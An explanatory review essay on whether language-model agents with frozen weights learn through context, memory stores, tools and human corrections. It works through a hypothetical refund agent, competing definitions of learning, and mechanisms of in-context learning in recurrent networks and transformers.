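# Do language-model agents learn when their weights stay fixed? Feedback loops through context, tools, memory and people

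## What a deployed agent is and where its feedback loops run

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or replying to a customer, and other software carries them out. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office work, often on tasks with many steps. The model is a neural network that uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights, and in most products they then stay fixed until the provider releases a new version of the model. The agent's behaviour can still change, because the results of its actions, notes from earlier jobs and corrections from people become part of the text the model receives next. Researchers disagree about how much these changes improve an agent, how long the improvement lasts and whether it counts as learning.

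### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself is a stateless text-in, text-out machine (Grootendorst, 2026, *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*). Stateless means that nothing from one computation stays in the model for the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because software resends the earlier messages with every new one. The text the model receives for one computation is its context, and the context window is the limit on that text's length. The weights are usually written θ, and a model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called frozen.

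The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the context, runs tools and keeps records. Grootendorst's teaching example does the core of this job in around 600 lines of code. The choices inside a harness still matter a good deal, and Grootendorst describes the same model placed in four open-source harnesses as "four completely different agents".

A tool is anything the harness can run on the model's behalf. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* describes every tool as taking a name and an input and returning a string of text. The model only writes text that names the tool and gives the input. The harness makes the call and adds the returned string to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The harness can also keep a log of everything that happens, which Anthropic calls the session. The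 log can grow far longer than the context window, so the harness has to summarise or leave out some of it when building the context, and Anthropic warns that it is difficult to know which parts later steps will need.

The agent's persistent state, written s, is whatever the harness keeps between tasks. It consists of notes, past cases, and "skills", which are written procedures that sometimes come with code. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that depend heavily on this state. Such an agent is asleep most of the time. When an event such as an incoming message or a timer wakes it, it does the work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep.

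An agent system consists of a model, a harness, tools and persistent state, and judging one part without the others is risky. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as its context filled, so they added context resets to the harness. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this behavior, so the resets became useless.

### Why providers keep the weights fixed

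A provider could in principle train its model further on each day's work. Most organisations don't, according to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), because this requires training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting, and means repeating evaluation and safety testing for every update.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when training on new material overwrites the weights behind them. Researchers had described the problem by 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper. It arises because the same weights take part in many abilities. No single entry in θ holds a shop's refund policy, so an engineer cannot update the policy by editing one entry. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, says that knowledge spread over billions of parameters is hard to audit and to update selectively. According to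 the review, these weaknesses pushed developers to move some of the burden out of the weights.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed systems by their risks and costs, recommends putting recent facts and preferences in an external memory, where an operator can correct or delete an item without retraining the model. Patterns that prove stable may later justify changing the weights, but such changes should be rarer than memory updates and checked with regression tests, which re-run old cases to see whether the results are still correct.

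### Open and closed loops

A heater on a timer runs from six to eight in the morning whatever the weather. Engineers call this an open loop because the room's temperature has no effect on what the heater does next. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the heater on when the reading is below the chosen level. The heat then changes the next reading.

An agent has counterparts to all of these. Its sensor is whatever returns results as text, such as a tool, a customer or a reviewer, and its action is the next message or tool call. The comparison is harder, because a goal like "handle this complaint properly" can't be subtracted from a result the way a thermostat subtracts one number from another. Sometimes an outside check supplies the comparison, such as a program's test suite or a person who knows the answer. Often, though, the model that chose the action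 also has to judge the result, and whatever misled it about the action may mislead it about the result too.

In a hypothetical shop, a customer-service agent can look up orders and propose refunds, but a supervisor must approve each refund before any money moves. (Abbas and colleagues give an example of the same division, in which an assistant may draft a refund explanation and still need a separate check before it issues the refund.) On Monday a customer returns one of three cushions, which list at $40 each but were sold as a set for $90. The agent proposes a refund of $40. The supervisor rejects it and corrects the amount to $30, a third of what the customer paid. On Tuesday a different customer returns one of two mugs, which list at $12 each but were sold as a pair for $18. The right refund is $9. What will the agent propose?

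### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* gives a compact way to write down what can change between Monday and Tuesday. Let e be the agent's experience, meaning the records and feedback available to learn from: here the conversation, the rejected proposal and the supervisor's answer. An update operator U takes the current weights, the current persistent state and the experience, and produces new versions of the weights and the state:

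(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The subscript n counts updates. Training on Monday's case would change θ, while saving a note about it would change s, and a system may do both. For a frozen model the rule shrinks to

Uₙ(θ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θ, sₙ₊₁)

so that everything the agent carries from one task to the next has to sit in s.

It may seem odd that behaviour can change when θ does not. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on an agent that revises its own library of skills, contains a formula that shows how. In slightly adapted notation, the probability that the agent takes action a on request x is

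P(a | x, s) = Σ μ(c | x, s) · p_θ(a | x, c)

where the sum runs over the items c that the harness might place in the context, μ is the probability that it picks item c, and p_θ is the frozen model's probability of taking action a once it has c in front of it. The weights fix p_θ for good. The state s determines which items exist and helps to determine which one comes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gets bundle refunds right 30% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with a good note in its context. Before Monday the agent's rate is 30%. If the supervisor's correction becomes a good note, and the harness retrieves that note for 60% of bundle refunds, the rate rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. The model is exactly the same as before.

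*Memento-Skills* concludes that if θ is fixed, all adaptation must come from the input. That is true of the model but not quite of the agent system, because a harness can also change what happens to the model's output. For example, after Monday the harness might block any refund larger than the customer's share of the bundle price.

All this weakens one argument for freezing the weights. A provider avoids re-testing θ, but a growing s can alter behaviour too, and the tests that the provider ran before release did not include it. Abbas and colleagues therefore measure drift on the whole system. They write g_t(x) for the kind of outcome that version t of the system gives to request x (answer, abstain, escalate to a person, authorise an action), and define drift as the probability that two consecutive versions differ:

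D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t₊₁(x)]

If 12 out of 1,000 stored requests move from "escalate" to "authorise", D is 0.012, and an engineer knows which 12 to inspect. D is deliberately limited to changes in the kind of outcome, so it stays at zero when an agent that used to propose $30 for the cushion now proposes $40. Abbas and colleagues advise pairing it with a score for correctness.

### Four timescales

**Within an attempt.** An attempt runs from the start of a task until the agent submits something for judgement. Suppose that on Monday the agent first looks up the order with a digit missing. The tool returns "no such order", the harness adds that string to the context, and the next call has the full number. Only the context has changed, not θ or s, and its effect ends with the session unless the harness saves something. Anthropic's hosted agents handle breakdowns the same way. If the container running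 an agent's code fails, the harness reports this to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can try again. But no tool returns an error for the $40, which looks possible because the customer paid $90 in total, so the loop can't detect this mistake.

**Between attempts.** The supervisor's rejection prompts the agent to try the same refund again, and this time it proposes $30. *Continual Learning Exam* includes this kind of loop by design. Actions return observations from simulated applications, and submissions return a grade. In one of its two settings, an agent that fails also gets diagnostic feedback and one chance to revise. In the refund case, the revision is almost trivial because the feedback contains the answer, so the agent can copy "$30" without any record of the reason for it.

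**Between sessions.** Tuesday's session opens with an empty log. If the harness kept nothing from Monday, the agent "starts from zero", as Tablan and colleagues put it, and will probably propose $12 for the mug. Monday can affect Tuesday through s only if the harness saved something and finds it again. The wording of the saved note matters as much as its existence. "Refund $30" is useless for a mug, whereas "for one item from a set, refund its share of the price paid" gives $9. Nobody knew on Monday that mugs were coming. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from this difficulty, that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic's partial answer is a process it calls "dreaming", which organises the memory and corrects mistakes.

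What happens on Monday can also affect Tuesday's agent without passing through s. If the supervisor adds a line about bundles to the shop's policy page, Tuesday's agent may find it with an ordinary search. Anyone crediting an improvement to the agent's memory has to rule out this route.

**Between model releases.** The provider may add cases like Monday's to its training data, and some later model will then have a different θ. This usually takes weeks or months, but it can be faster. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on real users' interactions and describes a process that produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. Notes can stay in use after the model that wrote them is replaced. When Tablan and colleagues gave each of two models the memory store that the other had built, both did better than with no memory.

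### Closure, correction and learning

People often run together three questions about these loops, and the evidence for each is different.

A feedback loop is closed if feedback affects the agent's later behaviour. The test is to change the feedback and see whether the agent's actions change with it. On Tuesday, the loop may fail to close because the harness never saved the note or fails to retrieve it, or because the model receives the note and proposes $12 anyway.

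A feedback loop provides correction if it reduces error on average. A closed loop can fail to do this, as when a thermostat beside a hot lamp keeps the room too cold. Similarly, an agent that saves the note "supervisors reject high refunds, propose less" will go on to underpay customers who are owed the full price. Across the 17 combinations of model and harness that *Continual Learning Exam* compares, feedback plus one revision raised the share of completed levels by a median of 5.3 percentage points. But the agent also gets a second try, and each level it passes unlocks another, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

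Learning, in the sense that matters for deployment, requires improvement that lasts and carries over to new tasks. A thermostat corrects the temperature all winter without getting better at it. Persistent state lets an agent continue work from one day to the next, but as *Continual Learning Exam* points out, it does not by itself show that the agent has become more capable. The natural comparison is with a stateless baseline, which is the same agent with nothing carried over from earlier tasks. The difference between their scores is the gain, and what it means depends on the tasks. Tablan and colleagues gave their agent each task four times, which suits a business where the same requests recur. But a rise in score over those four trials may come from a lesson about that particular task, so a different kind of task is a harder test of learning.

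The agent's existing abilities matter too. Plasticity is how well a system takes in new information, and stability is how well it keeps and reuses old information. An agent that gets the mug right on Tuesday but starts mishandling ordinary, undiscounted returns on Wednesday has gained plasticity at the expense of stability. Abbas and colleagues would say this agent has changed but not learned "in the operational sense". Others would not use the word "learning" for any agent whose weights stay fixed, however well it handles the mug.

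## What counts as learning when the weights stay fixed

Suppose the refund agent saved the rule about bundles in a note on Monday, found it on Tuesday and proposed the correct $9 for the mug. Everyone in the dispute over the word "learning" accepts that this can happen. They disagree about whether the note is part of the agent, as a memory is part of a person, or part of its surroundings, like a notice on the stockroom wall.

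### The diary argument

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares two people who have had the same useful experience. One wrote the lesson in a diary and uses it only when a new situation is similar enough to the old one to prompt a look at the diary. The other has internalised the lesson and can use it in any situation. The paper likens note-keeping agents to the diary writer. An agent would resemble the second person only if experience changed its weights or some other trained component.

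Xu and colleagues sum this up as θ_t = θ_0, where the weights after t sessions are still the ones the agent started with. Without its notes, the agent is therefore as competent after a thousand sessions as after none. They call this the frozen novice problem. In a 1981 study that they cite, Chi and colleagues found that physics novices grouped problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by underlying principles, such as the conservation of energy. On this view, expertise comes from reorganising what one knows, and storing more cases does not reorganise the model's own knowledge.

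The comparison with physics students is weaker than it looks, because an agent can store both a novice's note, such as "refund $30 for a cushion", and an expert's, such as "refund the item's share of the price paid", as text. Chi's distinction between novices and experts separates good notes from bad ones at least as well as it separates weights from notes.

Xu and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that an agent with notes may improve substantially, and that rules or programs can generalise perfectly while they are in the context. They think developers were right to ship retrieval, because operators can inspect and delete what is in a store. They also accept that a frozen model can infer a new rule from examples in its context, which researchers have deliberately trained some networks to do. But they argue that the model loses the new competence once the examples are removed.

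A frozen model's competence without its notes stays the same by construction, so no test score could refute that claim. Xu and colleagues also predict that note-keeping agents will sometimes need far more examples than trained ones to handle new combinations of familiar things. Their supporting theorem applies only where the frozen model's accuracy on such combinations stays below the target. They say that finding a domain where a frozen system consistently matches an updatable one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources, would falsify the prediction.

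Their boundary is also less sharp than θ_t = θ_0 suggests. Xu and colleagues count it as learning when a harness trains a small network to choose which notes to retrieve, even though the language model never changes. The harness that blocks oversized bundle refunds after Monday involves no training, but its rule applies to every refund and the model never has to look it up. By the standard of the diary story, that rule is closer to an internalised lesson than to a diary entry.

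### Otto's notebook

The diary argument assumes that a diary is outside the person who keeps it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers denied this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Their principle is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in someone's head, we should not exclude it just because it happens elsewhere.

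They don't extend this to every book Otto might open. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, consults it routinely, can easily get at the information, and trusts what he reads without checking. They add, more tentatively, the condition that the information is in the notebook because Otto accepted it in the past.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. They argue that a notebook can be vital to Otto's thinking without being part of it, and that it lacks features of human memory, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list. Clark replies that the address counts because of its role in guiding what Otto does, and that he never took connection alone to be enough. He adds that a creature could still remember things even if its memory worked very differently from ours.

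If Clark and Chalmers are right, whether an agent's notes count as its beliefs depends heavily on the design of the harness. A harness that loads the whole notes file into every context is close to Otto's situation. One that finds the bundle rule for only 60% of bundle refunds is more like Otto leaving his notebook at home 40% of the time. A note that an outsider slipped into the store would fail the condition that the agent accepted the information in the past.

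Even so, the argument isn't enough to show that note-keeping agents learn. Having an address in his notebook may count as remembering it, but it doesn't make Otto any better at finding museums. Similarly, the bundle rule is useful only because the model that reads it can already work out a share of a price, and nothing that happened on Monday improved that ability.

In *What is agent memory?*, Downes (2026) stresses that agent memory differs from human memory. In people, Downes writes, "The model is the memory". The brain never stops training, and the only separate memory that people read from and write to is external, such as sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks. However, the brain does have something like a fast store and a slow one. As Xu and colleagues recount, the hippocampus stores episodes quickly, while the neocortex slowly absorbs general patterns from them, partly during sleep.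 But both stores work by changing the brain itself, which is what matters for Downes's argument.

### The agent as weights plus context

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, counts an agent's notes as part of the agent. Its article on continual learning describes today's agents as "weights plus context". Two copies of one model with different contexts can behave like different agents, so the context is as much a part of the program as the weights are. Letta calls improvement through changes to the context "learning in token space" (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

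The company states the goal as low total error over a long series of tasks. With Lₙ for the error on task n and s for the learned context, the aim is to minimise

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, sₙ)

Research on continual learning has mostly focused on changing the weights, θ. Letta favors changing the learned context, s, instead. People can read it, restore an earlier version if an update does harm, and keep it when they switch to another model. Letta writes, "The weights are temporary; the learned context is what persists." Being able to keep the context matters most for an agent that runs for years, since its operator may change models many times.

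Letta calls appending raw experience "a poor approximation of learning" and proposes that agents use idle time to find contradictions in their notes and extract general patterns. Xu and colleagues object to this kind of proposal because they think rewriting the notes improves them but leaves the agent a novice. Their practical recommendations are similar, though. Letta expects agents eventually to distil their notes into weights, mainly for efficiency. Xu and colleagues want to keep retrieval for information that is temporary or specific to one user, and to add a separate, carefully controlled way to update the weights.

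In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose using two routes from the start and call both "learning". In-context learning happens when stored experience enters the context and changes what the model does, and in-weight learning happens when training changes the parameters. In their design, new experience goes into a long-term memory and can influence behaviour immediately. Much less often, the system replays what it has stored and trains the core model on it. They reject relying on notes alone because long contexts take a lot of compute and make models less reliable, and because a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment. They reject constant retraining because it makes models forget earlier learning. They do not test the design, so their paper is better evidence of how researchers now use the word "learning" than of which system works best.

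### Definitions that leave the mechanism open

Several well-known definitions of learning don't mention weights. In the textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. Here, T is bundle refunds, P is the share of correct proposals, and E is Monday's correction. With the invented figures used earlier, the agent's P rises from 30% to 66%, so it has learned by this definition.

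Whether the agent has learned can depend on the choice of T. Suppose bundles make up 5% of all returns, and the new note also lowers the agent's accuracy on ordinary returns from 98% to 96%. Over all returns, the agent gains 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 percentage points from bundles and loses 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 from ordinary returns, a net loss of 0.1. It has therefore learned if T is bundle refunds, but not if T is all returns.

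Psychologists also disagree about what counts as learning. In *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, De Houwer and Hughes (2023) define learning as a change in how a system responds to a stimulus, caused by regularities in the system's environment. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explains that the definition leaves out storage because different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition based on storage would make them hard to compare.

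This definition does not require improvement. An agent that concludes from what happened on Monday that supervisors dislike high refunds, and then underpays everyone, has learned according to De Houwer and Hughes but not according to Mitchell. De Houwer and Hughes also distinguish learning from programming. If a developer types the bundle rule into the agent's instructions, the agent's behaviour changes because someone altered the system, not because of its dealings with customers and supervisors.

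Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, object that a system can learn something without showing it. The agent may save the rule on Monday and see no bundles for a month. On a purely behavioural definition, there is no behaviour that counts as learning until the mug arrives, although a behaviourist can reply that the $9 will still be an effect of Monday. Lövdén and colleagues therefore require a change inside the system, without specifying what kind. They define learning as a system processing information from its environment in a way that changes the system's properties, and with them its possible behaviour and its reactions to that information.

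The definition is meant to cover machines and groups as well as organisms, so the answer depends on which system one asks about. The model has not learned, because it has not changed, but the agent system has learned. If the system is the whole shop, one member already knew the rule and has passed it to another.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make this dependence explicit in mathematics. They treat an agent as a function λ that takes the history h of all actions and observations so far and returns probabilities for the next action. They then choose a set of simpler agents, called a basis and written Λ_B. A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis for each history, so that

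λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

An agent that fits this description behaves as if it were searching the basis, switching from one member to another as experience comes in. It is a continual learner relative to that basis if the search never ends, meaning no history that could actually occur leaves it behaving like one fixed member of the basis forever.

Whether the refund agent is a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If each member of the basis is the complete agent system, including its procedure for keeping notes, with one particular setting of the weights, then a frozen agent always remains the same member and is not a continual learner. If each member is instead the frozen model with one fixed set of notes, then an agent that keeps revising its notes in ways that affect its proposals never stops moving between members, so it is a continual learner. If the notes stop changing after three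 months, it is no longer a continual learner, however much it learned in that time.

Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases it can be said to search over. They argue that this doesn't make the definition meaningless, because in practice the designer's resources suggest which basis to use. A company that can train a model will naturally think of the weights, while a company that rents one can change only the notes. Xu and colleagues have, in effect, chosen one basis and Letta another.

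An agent that switched between two refund policies forever would qualify, though the switching might not be useful. Its usefulness depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues tested two simple learners in a grid world that had ten hidden variants and a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing variant at each step. Over 250 runs, the learner that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than the one whose adjustments shrank to zero.

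### The sceptics' complaint

Some critics care less about the word "learning" than about an ability the models lack. In a June essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours on tools for rewriting transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. He rated the models "5/10" at these jobs and said that, unlike a human employee, they did not improve over time. He called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". By December, Patel (2025) was arguing that this created a dilemma for companies that pay to train specific office skills into models in advance. In his view, the training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and if they won't, human-level general intelligence is not close.

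The newsletter Interconnects replied that Patel had described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". It argued that a model could already make useful suggestions if its context held well-organised past posts and their performance figures, and it expected something that feels like rapid adaptation by 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a similar split among people who run AI laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As 2026 ends, agents with stored notes are in commercial use, and most of them run on frozen models. Whether Douglas was right depends partly on whether storing notes counts as learning.

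Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. Sutton rejected the idea that a language model's knowledge could be a starting point for learning from experience. He argued that actual knowledge has to be right about something, and that the language-model framework doesn't define what makes an action good. This objection is strongest when the agent has to judge its own work. In the shop, the supervisor's answer provides the missing standard, regardless of what the model learned from text.

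Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed argue that because the world is far more complex than any agent, an agent's approximations always need updating. This is a good reason for an agent to keep changing in some way, but it doesn't by itself show that the weights have to change.

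*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities worth up to 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. That ability includes applying rules, preferences or corrections consistently and unprompted over time, which is close to what the refund agent has to do.

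Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts and retrieval don't repair the deficit, and call both "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. Yet many of their sample questions test only behaviour, such as recalling a grocery list or the name of someone met yesterday. An agent with a notes file could answer these, so the objection to retrieval needs other support. Their practical argument is that long contexts take a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks, but better engineering could solve these problems. They also say that retrieving facts is no substitute for the integrated memory that "genuine learning" requires, an argument that depends on a view of what learning is.

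### Three tests on the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent has a twin, built from the same model, that keeps no notes. Instead, the shop trained the twin's weights on Monday's correction. As before, the original agent finds the rule in its notes for 60% of bundle refunds and gets 66% of them right. Suppose the twin also gets 66% of bundle refunds right.

If the shop deletes the store, the note-keeper falls back to 30% and the twin stays at 66%, as Xu and colleagues would expect. But if the shop restores the twin's original weights, the twin also falls to 30%. Removing whatever carries a lesson removes the lesson, so this test shows where the lesson was, not whether there was one. The test still matters in practice because a milder form of it happens every day. Whenever the search misses the note, the agent works as if the store were empty, which here happens on 40% of bundle refunds. The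 twin has nothing to look up, although it still gets a third of these refunds wrong for other reasons.

Next, the shop replaces the model and keeps the store. If the new model scores 50% unaided and 90% with the rule, the note-keeper now scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. The twin lost its training with its old weights, so it scores 50% until the shop trains it again. This result favours Letta, and it fits the experiment in which Tablan and colleagues gave two models each other's memory stores. But 74% overstates the note's benefit, because the stateless baseline has risen to 50%. The gain has shrunk from 36 points to 24, and the note would add nothing if the new model scored 90% unaided. The format of the store also matters. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that another model can easily reuse raw text, whereas memories saved in one model's internal representations may be useless to a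 different one.

Finally, the shop can give the agent a new kind of case. A customer bought a teapot, listed at $40, and four cups, listed at $10 each, as a set for $60, and returns one cup. The agent has to work out the cup's share of the price paid. Splitting the price equally among the five items gives $12, which is more than the cup costs on its own. Splitting it in proportion to list prices gives 10/80 of $60, or $7.50. Both methods give the same answer for the cushions and the mugs, because every item in those sets had the same list price. An agent that proposes $7.50 has therefore gone beyond its earlier cases. But to attribute that answer to what happened on Monday, the shop must also check how often the model gets $7.50 without the note.

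The table gives the verdicts on the note-keeping agent.

| Standard | Store deleted | Model replaced, store kept | Teapot set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: internalised learning | Fails: back to 30% | Fails: the lesson is still only in the store | Fails unless the score also rises with the note withheld |
| Letta: learning in token space | Does not apply: part of the agent is missing | Passes: gain of 24 points | Passes if it beats the stateless baseline |
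| Mitchell: improvement with experience | Fails: no better than before Monday | Passes if the program includes the store | Passes if T includes such sets and the score has risen |
| De Houwer and Hughes: changed response | The change is gone, but it did occur | Passes if the response still depends on Monday | Passes if Monday changed the answer, even to a wrong one |
| Abel and colleagues: endless search over sets of notes | Fails: nothing left to switch between | Needs a new basis, built on the new model | No verdict from a single case |

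Much of the disagreement in the first two columns is about what the word "learning" means. Xu and colleagues and Letta can accept every figure given for the deleted store and the replaced model and still differ over whether the agent learned. If one of them conceded, no refund decision would change. An operator can avoid the argument by reporting the agent's scores with the store, without it, and after a change of model.

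On the teapot set, however, people expect different results. Patel doubts that notes and long contexts can support the kind of improvement a human employee shows over weeks and months, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Interconnects expects better-organised context to achieve much of that improvement. Xu and colleagues expect a trained system to do better on new combinations wherever the frozen model can't infer the general rule from its context. In the earlier comparisons they review, updating the weights worked better on some tasks and using context worked better on others. They propose introducing an agent to concepts one at a time over many sessions, then testing it on combinations it has never seen. They would compare four versions of the agent with the same base model and equal resources. One would retrieve past cases, another would retrieve written rules, a third would train on its experience,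 and the last would combine retrieval with training. Xu and colleagues have not yet run this kind of comparison on a frontier model.

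## How a fixed network changes its behaviour within one context

Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can infer a new rule from examples in its context, and the refund agent relies on a similar ability whenever it applies a note. This is possible because a neural network's activations, the intermediate results between input and output, change with the input even though its weights stay fixed. If the weights encode a procedure for learning, the activations can hold what the model has learned so far.

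### Learning in activations

Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued in 1990 that networks with fixed weights can learn. The idea is easiest to see in a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and passes some of its activations, called the hidden state, on to the next step. Imagine a tiny network whose hidden state h estimates how often a slot machine pays out. After each play it receives r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and computes

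h_new = 0.5h + 0.5r

If h starts at 0.5, two wins raise it to 0.75 and then 0.875, and a loss then lowers it to 0.4375. The estimate changes with each result even though both weights stay at 0.5.

A person chose that rule. Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²* (2016), and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), trained recurrent networks to find their own rules. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards instead of correct answers, and trained each network on many related tasks so that it would adapt to a new one by itself.

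In RL², the network receives its own past actions and rewards along with each new observation. Its hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes of a task. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes it worthwhile for the network to explore early, because what it discovers in the first episode can help it earn rewards in later ones.

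Duan and colleagues tested the trained networks on multi-armed bandits, which are rows of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates. With 5 arms and 10 plays, the network averaged 6.7 wins over 1,000 problems, the same as UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has seldom tried. Random play averaged 5.0. With 50 arms and 500 plays, the network averaged 438.9 wins, fewer than the 463.7 of the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. But when they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched that method's performance. So fixed weights could implement a better procedure than the one the original training produced.

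### A step of gradient descent inside one layer

Most of today's language models are transformers, whose layers use attention to let each token draw on the activations of other tokens, rather than passing along a single hidden state. Fixed matrices turn each token's activations into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, then adds in those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The information that moves between tokens therefore depends on the context, even though the matrices stay the same.

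*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. Each step measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces it fastest. The construction uses linear attention, which omits softmax, the function that normally turns the match scores into proportions adding up to one.

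Suppose the context holds N examples, each a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new input x_test. A linear model predicts y = Wx, and its error on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

so the prediction for x_test changes by

ΔW · x_test = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x_test)

This last sum has the same form as linear attention. Each example contributes its error (the value), multiplied by how well its input (the key) matches the new input (the query). Von Oswald and colleagues give matrices that compute this sum when each token holds a pair (x, y). The key and query matrices keep x and drop y, the value matrix computes W₀x − y, where W₀ is the starting value of W, and a final matrix multiplies the result by η/N.

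Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and ask for the answer at x = 3. Let W₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, so that η/N = 0.15. Ordinary gradient descent gives ΔW = 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5 and predicts 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, part of the way to the correct answer, 6. The attention layer starts with the query token (3, 0) and computes this:

| Example | Value (0 − y) | Key × query | Product |
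|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30, and multiplying by 0.15 gives −4.5. The construction stores predictions with the sign reversed, so the answer is 4.5, the same as before, although the layer never computed W = 1.5.

The layer also changes the example tokens to (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), where the second entries are the errors that remain after the first step. If a second layer with the same matrices again uses only the examples, it takes another step and moves the prediction to 5.625. The same matrices also work for a different rule: if the examples are (1, −1) and (2, −2), the first layer outputs −2.25, a step towards −3.

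A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained layers from scratch. Each training task had a new random linear rule and ten examples. A single trained layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate, and its weights visibly matched the construction after a simple rescaling. Both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. Several proofs cited in *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) explain the match by showing that, for linear regression, one such layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent.

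The match with gradient descent is looser in more realistic networks. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and behaved more like a variant that also transforms the inputs. When softmax was restored, a single attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) could not match gradient descent, though two heads came much closer. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

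### Context as a temporary change to the weights

The construction needs very particular weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that holds for almost any weights. In a transformer, the output of attention passes to a small ordinary network, whose first layer multiplies it by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output at the query token when nothing else is in the context, and a_C the output when the context C is there too. Then

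W a_C = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W(a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Adding the context has exactly the same effect on this layer as leaving it out and changing the weights by ΔW. Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the two cancel and leave W(a_C − a), the difference the context made.

For example, let a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 2), and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). With the context, the layer computes W a_C = (4, 2). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), so W + ΔW has the rows (4, 1) and (2, 1), and multiplying it by a also gives (4, 2). Both rows of ΔW are multiples of aᵀ, so ΔW has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

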